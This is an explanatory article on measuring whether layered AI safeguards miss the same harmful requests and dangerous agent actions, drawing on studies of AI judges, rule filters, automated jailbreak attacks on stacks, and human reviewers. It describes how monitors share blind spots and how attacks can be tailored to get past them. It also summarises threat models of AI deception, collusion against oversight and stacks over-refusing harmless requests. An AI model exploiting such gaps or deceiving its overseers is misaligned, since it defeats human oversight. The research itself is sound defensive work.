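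*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses a related method to estimate how much of the web's text is written or edited by AI. Its model assumes that two detectors err independently. On 1.77 million English pages from before ChatGPT, both detectors wrongly flagged 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected under independence. But on AI-generated text from one test set, their misses had a correlation of 0.27, so the study probably underestimates the amount of AI text. The researchers left out a third detector, made by the same developer as one of the other two. It missed 36% of the texts that the developer's other detector missed, but only 4% of the texts that the other detector caught.

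Dividing the cases into groups can help, because independence then has to hold only within each group. *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) recommends this for population counts, using characteristics such as age, sex and region. In the thousand-request example it corrects the whole error:

| | Both stop | Only filter stops | Only later layer stops | Estimate of both missing |
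|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 722 | 38 | 38 | 2 |
| Disguised | 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

The estimates add up to the true 62 because the example has only two types of request and the layers are independent within each. Real disguises vary in difficulty, and any differences within a group would make the estimate too low again. The company would also have to know which disguises matter, including those that get past all its defenses.

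A third detector gives some information about dependence between the first two, but the final count still relies on an assumption that nobody can test. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, used four lists that together named 4,400 civilians killed in the Kosovo war. They estimated 9,691 deaths by assuming that two of the lists were independent, and 16,941 by making a more complicated assumption about all four. Assuming moderate positive dependence between those two lists raised the lower estimate to 12,942. They advise against giving any estimate if no assumption can be justified for a set of records.

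Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, make one of the two lists a random sample of the population, chosen without regard to the other list. The two lists are then independent by design, however unrepresentative the other list is, so there is no need to guess how they are related. They apply this method to breast cancer recurrences in Atlanta, combining hospital reports with a check of the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients. They count every recurrence that either source finds, and use the sample to estimate how many more there are among the patients neither source covers.

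A chatbot company could do the same by having reviewers read randomly chosen requests, but harmful requests are rare. If 99,000 harmless requests arrive with the thousand harmful ones, as in the earlier example, the chatbot answers the 98,072 requests that pass the filter, of which 62 are harmful. Reviewers who read 10,000 of these requests would find only about six harmful ones.

### How few requests get past a good filter

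The more harmful prompts a filter blocks, the fewer are left to test the layer behind it. In the Jev study, only 22 of 720 harmful prompts passed the filter, and the model refused 5 of them, or 22.7%. One standard method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 45% for the true refusal rate. The limits are the rates at which this result would become surprising. If the true rate were 7.8%, the model would refuse five or more of 22 prompts only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 45.4%, the model would refuse five or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The interval for the model's marginal rate, which uses all 720 prompts, is narrower, at about 24% to 30%.

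Even if the model had refused all 22, its true conditional success rate could still plausibly be as low as 85%.

To measure a conditional rate of about 61% to within 5 percentage points, a tester needs about 365 harmful requests that get past the filter. Getting that many takes about 2,300 harmful test requests if the filter misses 16% of them, and about 36,500 if it misses 1%.

Corrections for verification bias also become unreliable when there are few known misses. In Cronin and Vickers' example, the scan's corrected sensitivity is 57% if five of the 40 biopsied people with normal scans have cancer. It would be 77% with two such cancers, 87% with one and 100% with none. They also simulated a study of 5,000 people in which only a tenth had the definitive test. That study estimated the scan's overall accuracy about as precisely as a study of 100 people who all had the test.

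With so few cases, a test for dependence will often miss dependence that exists. The Jev interval of 8% to 45% includes the model's marginal rate of 27%, so the data don't show that the filter and the model depend on each other. But they are also consistent with the model refusing only 10% of what passes the filter, or as much as 40%. To support a claim of independence, a researcher has to decide in advance how much dependence is small enough to ignore, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit.

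Yang tested whether the fixed rules and each of four AI judges miss actions independently. The main test used the odds ratio, which is the odds that one safeguard misses an action when the other misses it, divided by the odds that it misses an action when the other catches it. An odds ratio of 1 means independence, and Yang required the interval around the measured ratio to lie between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairs passed. For three of them, 560 actions were too few to pass even if the measured odds ratio had been exactly 1.

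All four pairs passed a second test, which required φ to be below 0.30. But so did a pair of AI judges with an odds ratio of 8.5. One of those judges missed 8 actions and the other missed 95, so φ couldn't have exceeded 0.27 even if the second judge had missed all 8 of the actions the first one missed. Yang had included the pairs of judges to check the test, and discarded the test when this pair passed. The study therefore concluded that it had detected no dependence between the rules and the judges, but had not shown that they were independent.

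## What measurements of AI safeguards show

Yang tested five checks on AI agents' actions. Each of the 1,119 test actions had a label for the right response: block (560), warn (180) or allow (379). The 560 actions labelled "block" are the dangerous ones described earlier.

One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that each look for a pattern in the action's text. The other four were AI judges that read the action and give a verdict. These were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Yang did not show the judges the written description that came with each action, because 126 of the 560 descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that revealed the answer.

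### One judge behind two filters

Haiku and Opus are the two equally accurate judges described earlier. Yang's counts show how Opus would do as the later layer behind either the rules or Haiku:

| | Rules as the filter | Haiku as the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions the filter passes | 75 | 59 |
| Opus misses among these | 7 (9%) | 29 (49%) |
| Dangerous actions the filter blocks | 485 | 501 |
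| Opus would miss among these | 52 (11%) | 30 (6%) |
| Opus misses among all 560 | 59 (10.5%) | 59 (10.5%) |

Opus does much worse behind Haiku because Haiku has already removed most of the actions that are easy for Opus to catch. Haiku by itself is a more accurate filter than the rules, but four times as many dangerous actions get past Haiku and Opus together as get past the rules and Opus together.

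It is unclear why the judges' misses overlap so much. Yang considered whether disguised or encoded commands might fool them all, but disguised actions got past two judges at once less often than plain ones did. Very few disguised actions got past any pair, so this is weak evidence against that explanation.

Nobody adapted the test actions to get past the checks. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them, so these miss rates don't measure how well the checks would withstand a deliberate attack.

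### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*. This is the number of independent layers, all with the same miss rate, that would let through the same share of dangerous actions. For that common miss rate, Yang uses the geometric mean of the real layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. The formula is

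equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the miss rates)

Suppose two layers each miss 10%. If 1% gets past both, as independence predicts, they count as 2 layers. If 10% gets past both, they count as 1, and if about 3.2% does, they count as 1.5. The count can exceed 2 if the layers tend to miss different inputs. Haiku and Opus each miss 10.5%, and 5.2% gets past both, so they count as 1.32 layers. The rules and Opus count as 2.06.

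The formula can flatter a pair whose miss rates are far apart. If one layer misses 1% and the other misses 50%, the geometric mean is about 7.1%. Suppose the weaker layer misses everything that the stronger one misses. It then adds nothing, and the pair misses 1%, but the formula gives 1.74 layers. Yang therefore reports a floor beside each result, which is the value the formula would give if the overlap were complete:

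floor = ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the miss rates)

The floor is 1 only when all the layers have the same miss rate. The checks could also answer "review", which passes the action to a human, and Yang calculated every result both ways, with reviews as catches and with reviews as misses. The floors are in brackets:

| Stack | Reviews count as catches | Reviews count as misses |
|---|---|---|
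| Two judges (six pairs) | 1.21–1.57 (1.00–1.41) | 1.22–1.44 (1.02–1.17) |
| Rules and one judge (four pairs) | 1.80–2.13 (1.06–1.36) | 1.86–2.09 (1.01–1.09) |
| All four judges | 1.79 (1.61) | 1.65 (1.13) |
| Rules and all four judges | 2.25 (1.69) | 2.77 (1.14) |

Four judges together provide less protection than two independent layers would. When reviews are counted as misses, all four judges missed the same 19 actions, and adding the rules reduced that number to 2. The figures in the last row are imprecise because they depend on those 2 actions.

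The pairs that include the rules score close to 2, although Yang's test did not establish that they were independent. They score clearly higher than the other pairs only when Yang combines the three collections the actions came from. Within each collection they still score higher, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

A fourth collection, from another team, gave a weaker result. The results cover the 558 of its 598 risky shell commands that all three judges in this test answered. Every check missed most of these, and the rules missed 431. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, pairs that combined the rules with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, and pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. In the main study, with reviews counted as misses, the corresponding ranges were 0.86 to 1.10 and 0.08 to 0.33. Some commands were probably hard for every check to catch. When Yang compared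 commands of similar difficulty, two of the three pairs with rules showed no remaining dependence.

The judges' miss rates varied a lot between model versions. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. Yang also found that an older version of Opus had answered 50 of the 112 batches of actions meant for Opus 5. In most cases, only a log of which model replied showed the switch. But when Yang repeated the tests with fixed versions, two judges were still worth only 1.20 to 1.37 layers, while the rules with one judge were worth 1.88 to 2.18. In these tests, the kind of safeguard predicted the overlap much better than a model's name predicted its accuracy.

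### A better filter that stops nothing new

Adding rules to three judges had helped far more than adding a fourth judge. Yang also expanded the rules with an extra set for cloud computing. When reviews are counted as misses, this cut the number of actions the rules missed on their own from 78 to 62, a 20% reduction. But among the actions that had got past three judges, the expanded rules caught exactly the same ones as the original rules.

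Nearly all of the gain came from one collection of 87 dangerous actions. When reviews count as catches, the original rules missed 46 of these and the improved rules missed 29. All four judges already caught the 17 additional actions that the improved rules caught, so improving the filter makes the later layer look worse. Sonnet would miss the same 3 actions with either set of rules, but its conditional success rate would fall from 93% of 46 actions to 90% of 29, with no change in total harm.

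A safeguard that misses most dangerous actions can also catch some that others miss, so its miss rate alone is not enough to predict what it will add. A simple list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions but caught 9 that had got past three judges. The 9 is a total over the four possible sets of three judges, again with reviews counted as misses.

Accuracy still matters even when the layers' misses are independent, because a layer that misses half of the dangerous actions lets through about half of whatever the other layer misses. The original rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two of the collections but 53% (46 of 87) in the third, which covers cloud accounts, databases and other areas the rules were not written for. When reviews counted as misses, the rules with a judge let through significantly fewer actions than two judges did in all 12 of Yang's comparisons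 on the largest collection. On the third collection, the rules with a judge had the advantage in only one of the 12.

### When a safeguard asks a human

GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to human review, while no other check sent more than 17. It was easily the most accurate judge if reviews count as catches, missing 8 actions (1.4%), but an ordinary one if they count as misses, missing 55 (9.8%).

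Whether reviews counted as catches changed five of Yang's conclusions, and counting them made GPT-5.5 look better each time. Besides the change in its accuracy, when reviews didn't count, GPT-5.5's misses no longer looked unusually independent of the other judges' misses, and the apparent benefit of using judges from two companies halved. The number of dangerous actions that GPT-5.5 caught and the other three judges missed fell from 21 to 13. The rules combined with one judge significantly outperformed two judges in all 12 comparisons in the largest collection, instead of 6.

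The right choice depends on what happens after the referral, and Yang's study had no human reviewers. If reviewers stopped 80% of the 47 referred actions, about 9 would get through, and GPT-5.5 and the reviewers together would miss about 3% of all dangerous actions. If no reviewer was available and the system ran the referred actions anyway, 9.8% of all dangerous actions would get through.

### Three kinds of joint failure

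Yang gave every check the same actions. An attacker can instead tailor each attempt to the safeguard it has to get past, and two safeguards can then fail to prevent the same harm without ever failing on the same prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

| Quantity | What the safeguards face | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | The same harmful goal, with a separate prompt tailored to each safeguard | Whether an attacker can achieve the same goals against each safeguard |
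| Failure on the same prompt | One prompt for both safeguards | The joint miss rate |
| Failure of the assembled stack | An attacker who works against all the safeguards at once | What the operator of the system actually faces |

Suppose an attacker has found prompts that achieve the same goal against each of two safeguards, but each prompt works against only one of them. The safeguards share a vulnerability, but to get past both when they are stacked, the attacker must find another prompt that works against both.

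Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards one at a time on Vicuna-7B, a small open model with weak safety training. Two filters examined surface features of the text, and two detectors read the model's internal activity. A guard model, a separate AI model trained to classify harmful content, checked both the prompt and the reply. The last two were an instruction encouraging refusals and a method that ran several slightly altered copies of the prompt and returned an answer typical of the majority. An automated attacker pursued 100 harmful goals against each safeguard, in three runs with different random choices.

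For the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model, the correlations between failures ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Taken alone, these would suggest that the safeguards share serious weaknesses. But the attack's successes in different runs against the model with no safeguards had an average correlation of 0.62. Only five of the 15 pairs exceeded this, by 0.026 at most, which is well within the variation between runs. The safeguards' failures were not independent, but the study found no evidence that any pair shared a weakness beyond some goals being easier to achieve than others. (Yang cites correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 for this study, which appear to come from an earlier version.)

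The six pairs that included the guard model had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11, because the guard model stopped nearly every attempt and its results therefore varied too little to produce a strong correlation.

The researchers then estimated how much of the correlation came from the difficulty of the goals, measured by how often the attack succeeded without any safeguards. Adjusting for difficulty reduced the average correlation of the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, a fall of 71%. The estimate was 83% with a second method, a statistical model in which difficulty is the only thing the safeguards have in common. For Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more readily, the first method gave only 34%. The correlations for this model were much less certain because the attack succeeded on only about 15% of goals, compared with 74% for Vicuna.

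Automated graders classified replies as harmful or not, but they were not very reliable. One of the researchers read 618 replies, mostly difficult cases, and judged 494 harmful, while the graders had counted 402. The main result still held with the human judgments, as none of the 15 pairs exceeded the level set by the runs without safeguards.

### Safeguards that do nothing

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every safeguard on the same 800 prompts from their attacks to measure how often safeguards failed on the same prompt. One surface filter and one internal detector blocked none of the prompts, so every harmful answer that got past one also got past the other, and their failures had a correlation of 1. This was because neither had any effect on these prompts, not because they shared a subtle blind spot. The researchers could tell because they had also run the prompts without safeguards.

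A safeguard can block many prompts and still add little protection. With Llama-2, the other internal detector blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but almost all of these would have failed without it, so the results with and without the detector had a correlation of 0.965. This is close to the extreme case in which a filter blocks only prompts that the later layer would have stopped.

Detectors that read a model's internal activity may often duplicate its refusals. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared 38 ways of reading signs of harm with the model's own tendency to refuse. Every one that did better than the refusals was tied to the model's decision about whether to refuse. In tests of three models, between 366 and 568 persuasively worded harmful requests per model got past both an internal monitor and a separate guard model and were answered.

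### Attacking the whole stack

The simplest way to predict how often a stack will fail is to attack each safeguard separately and count the goals on which every one of them failed. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this prediction with attacks on the assembled stack:

| Stack | Predicted failures | Strongest safeguard alone | Measured failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven, Vicuna | 1.7% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
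| Six without the guard model, Vicuna | 47.3% | 64.7% | 57.3% |
| Six without the guard model, Llama-2 | 1.3% | 5.3% | 6.3% |

With all seven safeguards, there were too few failures to test the prediction. Both stacks of six failed significantly more often than predicted. On Vicuna, the six safeguards together were about 7 points better than the strongest one alone, compared with the 17 points predicted from separate tests. On Llama-2, they did no better than the strongest one. None of the four pairs the researchers assembled did better than its stronger member.

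Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between measured and predicted success rates to interactions between safeguards. Much of it could instead come from random variation between attack runs. Against Vicuna without safeguards, a run succeeded on about 74% of goals. With a correlation of 0.62 between runs, two runs would both succeed on about 67% of them. Counting only the goals on which both runs succeeded would understate the success of a single run by 7 points, even without any safeguards. The pair made up of the two surface filters, which did almost nothing, also had a gap of about 7 points (72% measured, 65% predicted). Whatever the cause, the prediction was too optimistic about the safeguards to rely on.

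The evidence that safeguards interact is stronger for harmless requests, since no attacker was rewriting those. When each of the seven safeguards was tested separately, the model refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts under at least one of them. With the safeguards combined, it refused 83, including 23 that it had not refused under any single safeguard. On another set of harmless prompts, the model with the combined safeguards refused 398 of 400. Without safeguards, it refused only 8 of the 100 and about 16% of the 400. A stack can therefore refuse far more harmless requests than tests of its parts suggest.

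The results also depend on the attacker. The guard model let through 3% of attempts by the first attacker but 19% by a second, which had tried about one thirtieth as many prompts. Any miss rate or correlation that includes the guard model therefore varies with the attacker. The study used two small, fairly old models and single-message attacks, so it can't show how the safeguards of a current commercial system would perform.

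### Models from different companies

A company might try to avoid shared misses by buying its filter and its later layer from different vendors. Yang tested this with a fifth judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When reviews counted as misses, each pair of the DeepSeek judge and another judge was worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as pairs of Claude models (1.22 to 1.32).

Studies of other tasks also find that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same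 answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Agreement between two models when both are wrong is a different measure from the joint miss rate, which is how often both are wrong. Two models that each get 10% of questions wrong might both be wrong on only 1%, as independence predicts, yet choose the same wrong answer on every one of those questions. The joint miss rate is the measure that matters for a filter and a later layer.

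More capable models tend to share more errors. Kim and colleagues found this even after accounting for the models' companies and sizes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone. They also found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form. A developer who uses one model to check another should therefore look for a checker that makes different mistakes, and choosing one from a different company doesn't guarantee that.

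The pattern also appears in more recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, all from different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one test set. But two of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. When one was wrong, another was also wrong roughly 60% of the time, compared with about 8% overall.

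On a set of safety questions, the three judges averaged 71% accuracy, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. Adding weaker judges helped there, because strong and weak judges shared few errors. A panel of six leading models and five small open ones was right 71% of the time, compared with 67% for the six alone. But on the first test set, the three strong judges beat the mixed panel, 93% to 92%. Hossain and colleagues found the same trade-off between accuracy and independence as the studies of software versions did.

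Researchers often describe such panels by an effective number of judges:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation)

where *n* is the real number of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when independence predicts fewer than one.

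The effective number describes how much information a panel's votes contain, while Yang's measure describes how often all layers fail together. If Kohli's nine judges formed a stack that failed only when all nine were wrong, they would be equivalent to about 2.6 layers under Yang's formula. Adding judges could still reduce the stack's misses, but far more slowly than expected from multiplying the judges' individual miss rates.

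Choosing judges from different companies makes their errors less correlated in some tests. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shopping, and found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. By the same formula, the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The overlap is stronger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

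Similar models can fail on different prompts. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) collected 41,944 replies from seven open models, or 5,992 prompts if every model received each one. Only 8.5% of the prompts drew a harmful reply from any model, and only 3.5% of those, or about 18 prompts, drew one from all seven. The failures were still far from independent, because at least 93% of the replies to prompts labelled malicious were safe, and independent failures at that rate would almost never produce even one prompt on which all seven models failed. But for most of the harmful replies, at least one other model answered the same prompt safely.

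### How much is due to difficulty

Under Eckhardt and Lee's model, hard inputs should explain many of these shared errors, but estimates of the share vary widely. Yang measured each action's difficulty by how many of the other checks missed it, and attributed between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on which checks went into the score and how reviews were counted. Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 people disagreed about each question. On the main set of questions, difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's real accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges, or 14% with finer categories. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by the errors of small open models. On their first test set, adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlation between the leading models.

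Estimates of difficulty differ partly because difficulty depends on who is attempting the task. Every leading model may get a question wrong that people and small models usually get right, perhaps because the leading models were trained on similar data. A measure based on people's answers would rate that question easy and leave the shared mistake unexplained, while one based on other leading models' answers would rate it hard. A shared mistake on a question rated easy therefore doesn't prove that the models have a common flaw, and they may have one even if the question is rated hard.

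A developer choosing a later layer can directly measure whether a candidate catches what the filter misses, and that matters more for the choice than the explanation does. The explanation is more useful for deciding what to try next. If people find an input easy to judge but every AI judge gets it wrong, a human reviewer or a fixed rule may help more than another AI judge.

### Failure modes of alignment techniques

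Researchers can't yet measure whether methods for making highly capable AI safe would fail together, because the conditions that might defeat them mostly haven't arisen. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) use theoretical analysis to judge whether each of seven techniques would be vulnerable to seven *failure modes*. They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain.

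Three of the techniques train a model on feedback, which comes from people, from an AI that follows written principles, or, in weak-to-strong generalization, from a weaker model. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes the internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AIs, and their combined work trains a stronger one.

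The failure modes are:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to accept the expense or the loss of performance.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' aims.
- **Collusion:** AIs cooperate to undermine the systems that oversee them.
- **Emergent misalignment:** narrow training, for instance on insecure computer code, makes a model behave badly in many other ways.
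- **Evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalization:** good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable, and a question mark means that they consider the answer unclear:

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalization |
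|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | ? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | ? | no | ? | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

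The three feedback techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training, but they have almost identical weaknesses. Dung and Mai therefore think relying on them alone is risky. Debate and representation engineering look more complementary, since generalization is the only failure mode that clearly affects both. But nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model or that the two can be combined.

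Some of the table's entries are doubtful even by Dung and Mai's own account. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, and that very high capability is a failure mode of Scientist AI, so their text is less favourable to both techniques than the table is.

Counting shared failure modes also doesn't give the chance that two techniques fail together. Suppose a condition has a 10% chance of arising, and each of two techniques fails half the time when it arises and never otherwise. Each technique then has a 5% chance of failing. If their failures are independent once the condition has arisen, both fail 2.5% of the time, ten times the 0.25% that multiplying their overall failure rates would give. If they always fail in the same cases, both fail 5% of the time. The table would show "yes" in both rows in either case.

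Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual failure modes to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as existing techniques. Yang's results with fixed rules and AI judges support this for known kinds of dangerous action. But the rules' 53% miss rate in the unfamiliar collection shows that a technique also has to work reasonably well in the conditions where the others fail.

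## When the filter changes the later layer or the people sending inputs

The guarantee that a filter can't add misses no longer holds if the filter changes how the later layer works or what people send.

### The same-input test

Researchers can test whether a filter changes the later layer itself by giving that layer the same inputs with and without the filter. Because the inputs are identical, selection can't explain a difference in how many the layer stops, so the difference is the filter's effect unless it is due to chance. If the layer behaves partly at random, the test needs enough inputs or repeats to rule out chance.

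The reviewer in the earlier example stops 80 of 100 harmful requests alone and 63 of 70 behind a filter. Putting those same 70 requests into an unfiltered queue would show whether the reviewer has improved. If the reviewer stops 63 of them there too, the filter has only changed the mix of requests. If the reviewer stops 56, the filter accounts for 7 extra catches.

This test is often unnecessary for a chatbot's model. If the model handles each request separately, a filter that only blocks requests doesn't affect its replies to the rest, as the Jev study assumed when it reused stored replies. A filter can change the model's behaviour only in some other way, such as by attaching a score to the request or changing what the model learns during training.

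Reviewers adapt to the whole queue, so a fair test has to keep the test items the same and change the other items. Reviewers also remember what they have read, so the two readings of the test items should be far apart in time or come from different reviewers chosen at random.

### Reviewers who rarely find anything

A good filter makes harmful requests rare among those that reach reviewers. In the example of 100,000 requests, the filter cut the harmful share from 1% to 0.16%. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect.

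Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated the low prevalence effect in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task in which they varied how many of the images contained a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a later paper on remedies, reports that their participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Other researchers have since found the effect in searches for letters, driving hazards and skin lesions, and among professional airport screeners.

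The closest thing to a same-input test is a breast screening study, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half of the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the special session, according to a news summary of the study, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. A special session differs from a working day in other ways, such as the number of interruptions, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

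Even so, a filter increases the number of harmful items missed only if it raises the reviewer's miss rate by a larger factor than it reduces the number of harmful items. Suppose a reviewer faces 10,000 harmful items and 10,000 harmless ones, and misses 7% of the harmful ones, or 700. To bring the harmful share down to 1%, a filter that passes every harmless item has to block about 9,900 of the harmful ones. The reviewer then misses 30% of the remaining 100, so misses fall from 700 to 30 even though the reviewer is about four times as likely to miss any given harmful item.

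The effect may be stronger when targets are already rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study in which players of an airport-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. At frequencies of exactly 1% and 0.15%, players would miss about 80 common items and 110 ultra-rare ones in 100,000 bags. A filter that cut an item's frequency from 1% to 0.15% would then increase the number that went undetected. The results show that rarity could cancel the benefit of a moderately good filter, but not that it does, because the two groups contained different items and the common ones may have appeared much more often than 1% of the time.

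This happens partly because people give up sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on X-ray screening, reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects, answer "absent" faster and need more evidence before they answer "present". They therefore miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms. Some misses may be slips, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who nearly always press the "absent" button can get into the habit of pressing it too quickly.

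Most attempts to fix the problem have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. But the rarity of targets no longer mattered when people were instructed to pick the item that looked most like a target, whether or not one was there. It mattered again when they then had to decide whether the item they picked was a target.

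Mixing in extra targets works better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. In the ordinary trials, one display in ten contained a T and participants got no feedback. When the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, in which a T appeared at least half the time, participants found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Further experiments suggested that the extra trials worked by making targets seem more common, and that they mainly helped people find the kinds of targets they contained.

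A company could copy this by adding known harmful requests to its reviewers' queue, much as airports in many countries already insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of bags. The added requests should resemble the harmful ones that get past the filter. In the running example, most of those are disguised, so adding undisguised ones would do little to help reviewers find the disguised ones.

The method has limits. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier tests of seven remedies by Wolfe and colleagues. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with inserted known cases detected no more cancers than having two people read each scan.

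Reviewers may also be less careful because they trust the filter, which is separate from the effect of rarity. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* discusses software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist to inspect. A radiologist who trusts the marks might search the unmarked areas less carefully. The rarity experiments can't measure this effect because their participants had no filter to trust. To measure it, researchers could give every reviewer the same queue and tell only half of them that software had already screened it.

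### Filtering what a model learns from

Language models first learn from a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, developers then train them to be helpful and to refuse some requests. If a filter removes harmful documents before pretraining, safety training starts from a different model and may work better or worse.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a case where it worked worse. They trained versions of a small model, Olmo-1B, on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum with a lot of abusive content. They then tried several ways of making each version less toxic. An automated tool rated the models' responses to 3,000 prompts from a test set called ToxiGen, on a scale from 0 to 100:

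| Later step | Toxicity, clean data only | Toxicity, 10% of data from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity while it writes. The model trained only on clean data was less toxic than the one also trained on 4chan text before any later step, but more toxic after every later step in the table. Leaving out the 4chan text therefore made the later steps less effective, and this loss outweighed the initial benefit. Selection can't explain this, because both models received the same prompts.

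Li and colleagues argue that a model must be trained on enough toxic text to represent toxicity separately from other ideas, so that steering can reduce toxicity without disturbing much else. In a tiny network that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, the features with the least training data overlapped most with others, and the overlap shrank as the researchers added data. In Olmo-1B, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity recognized toxic text slightly more accurately when the model's training data had included 4chan.

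The advantage is less clear after accounting for the side effects of steering. Strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained on 4chan. At settings where the two models predicted ordinary text about equally well, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on a second test set (14.3 against 13.3). Toxicity after steering also rose again when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data.

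In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured whether models know facts related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and removed documents on potentially dangerous biology from the training data of some. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on questions about this material and about as well on general knowledge. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing facts for 10,000 steps of further training, more than ten times as long as models with existing post-training safeguards.

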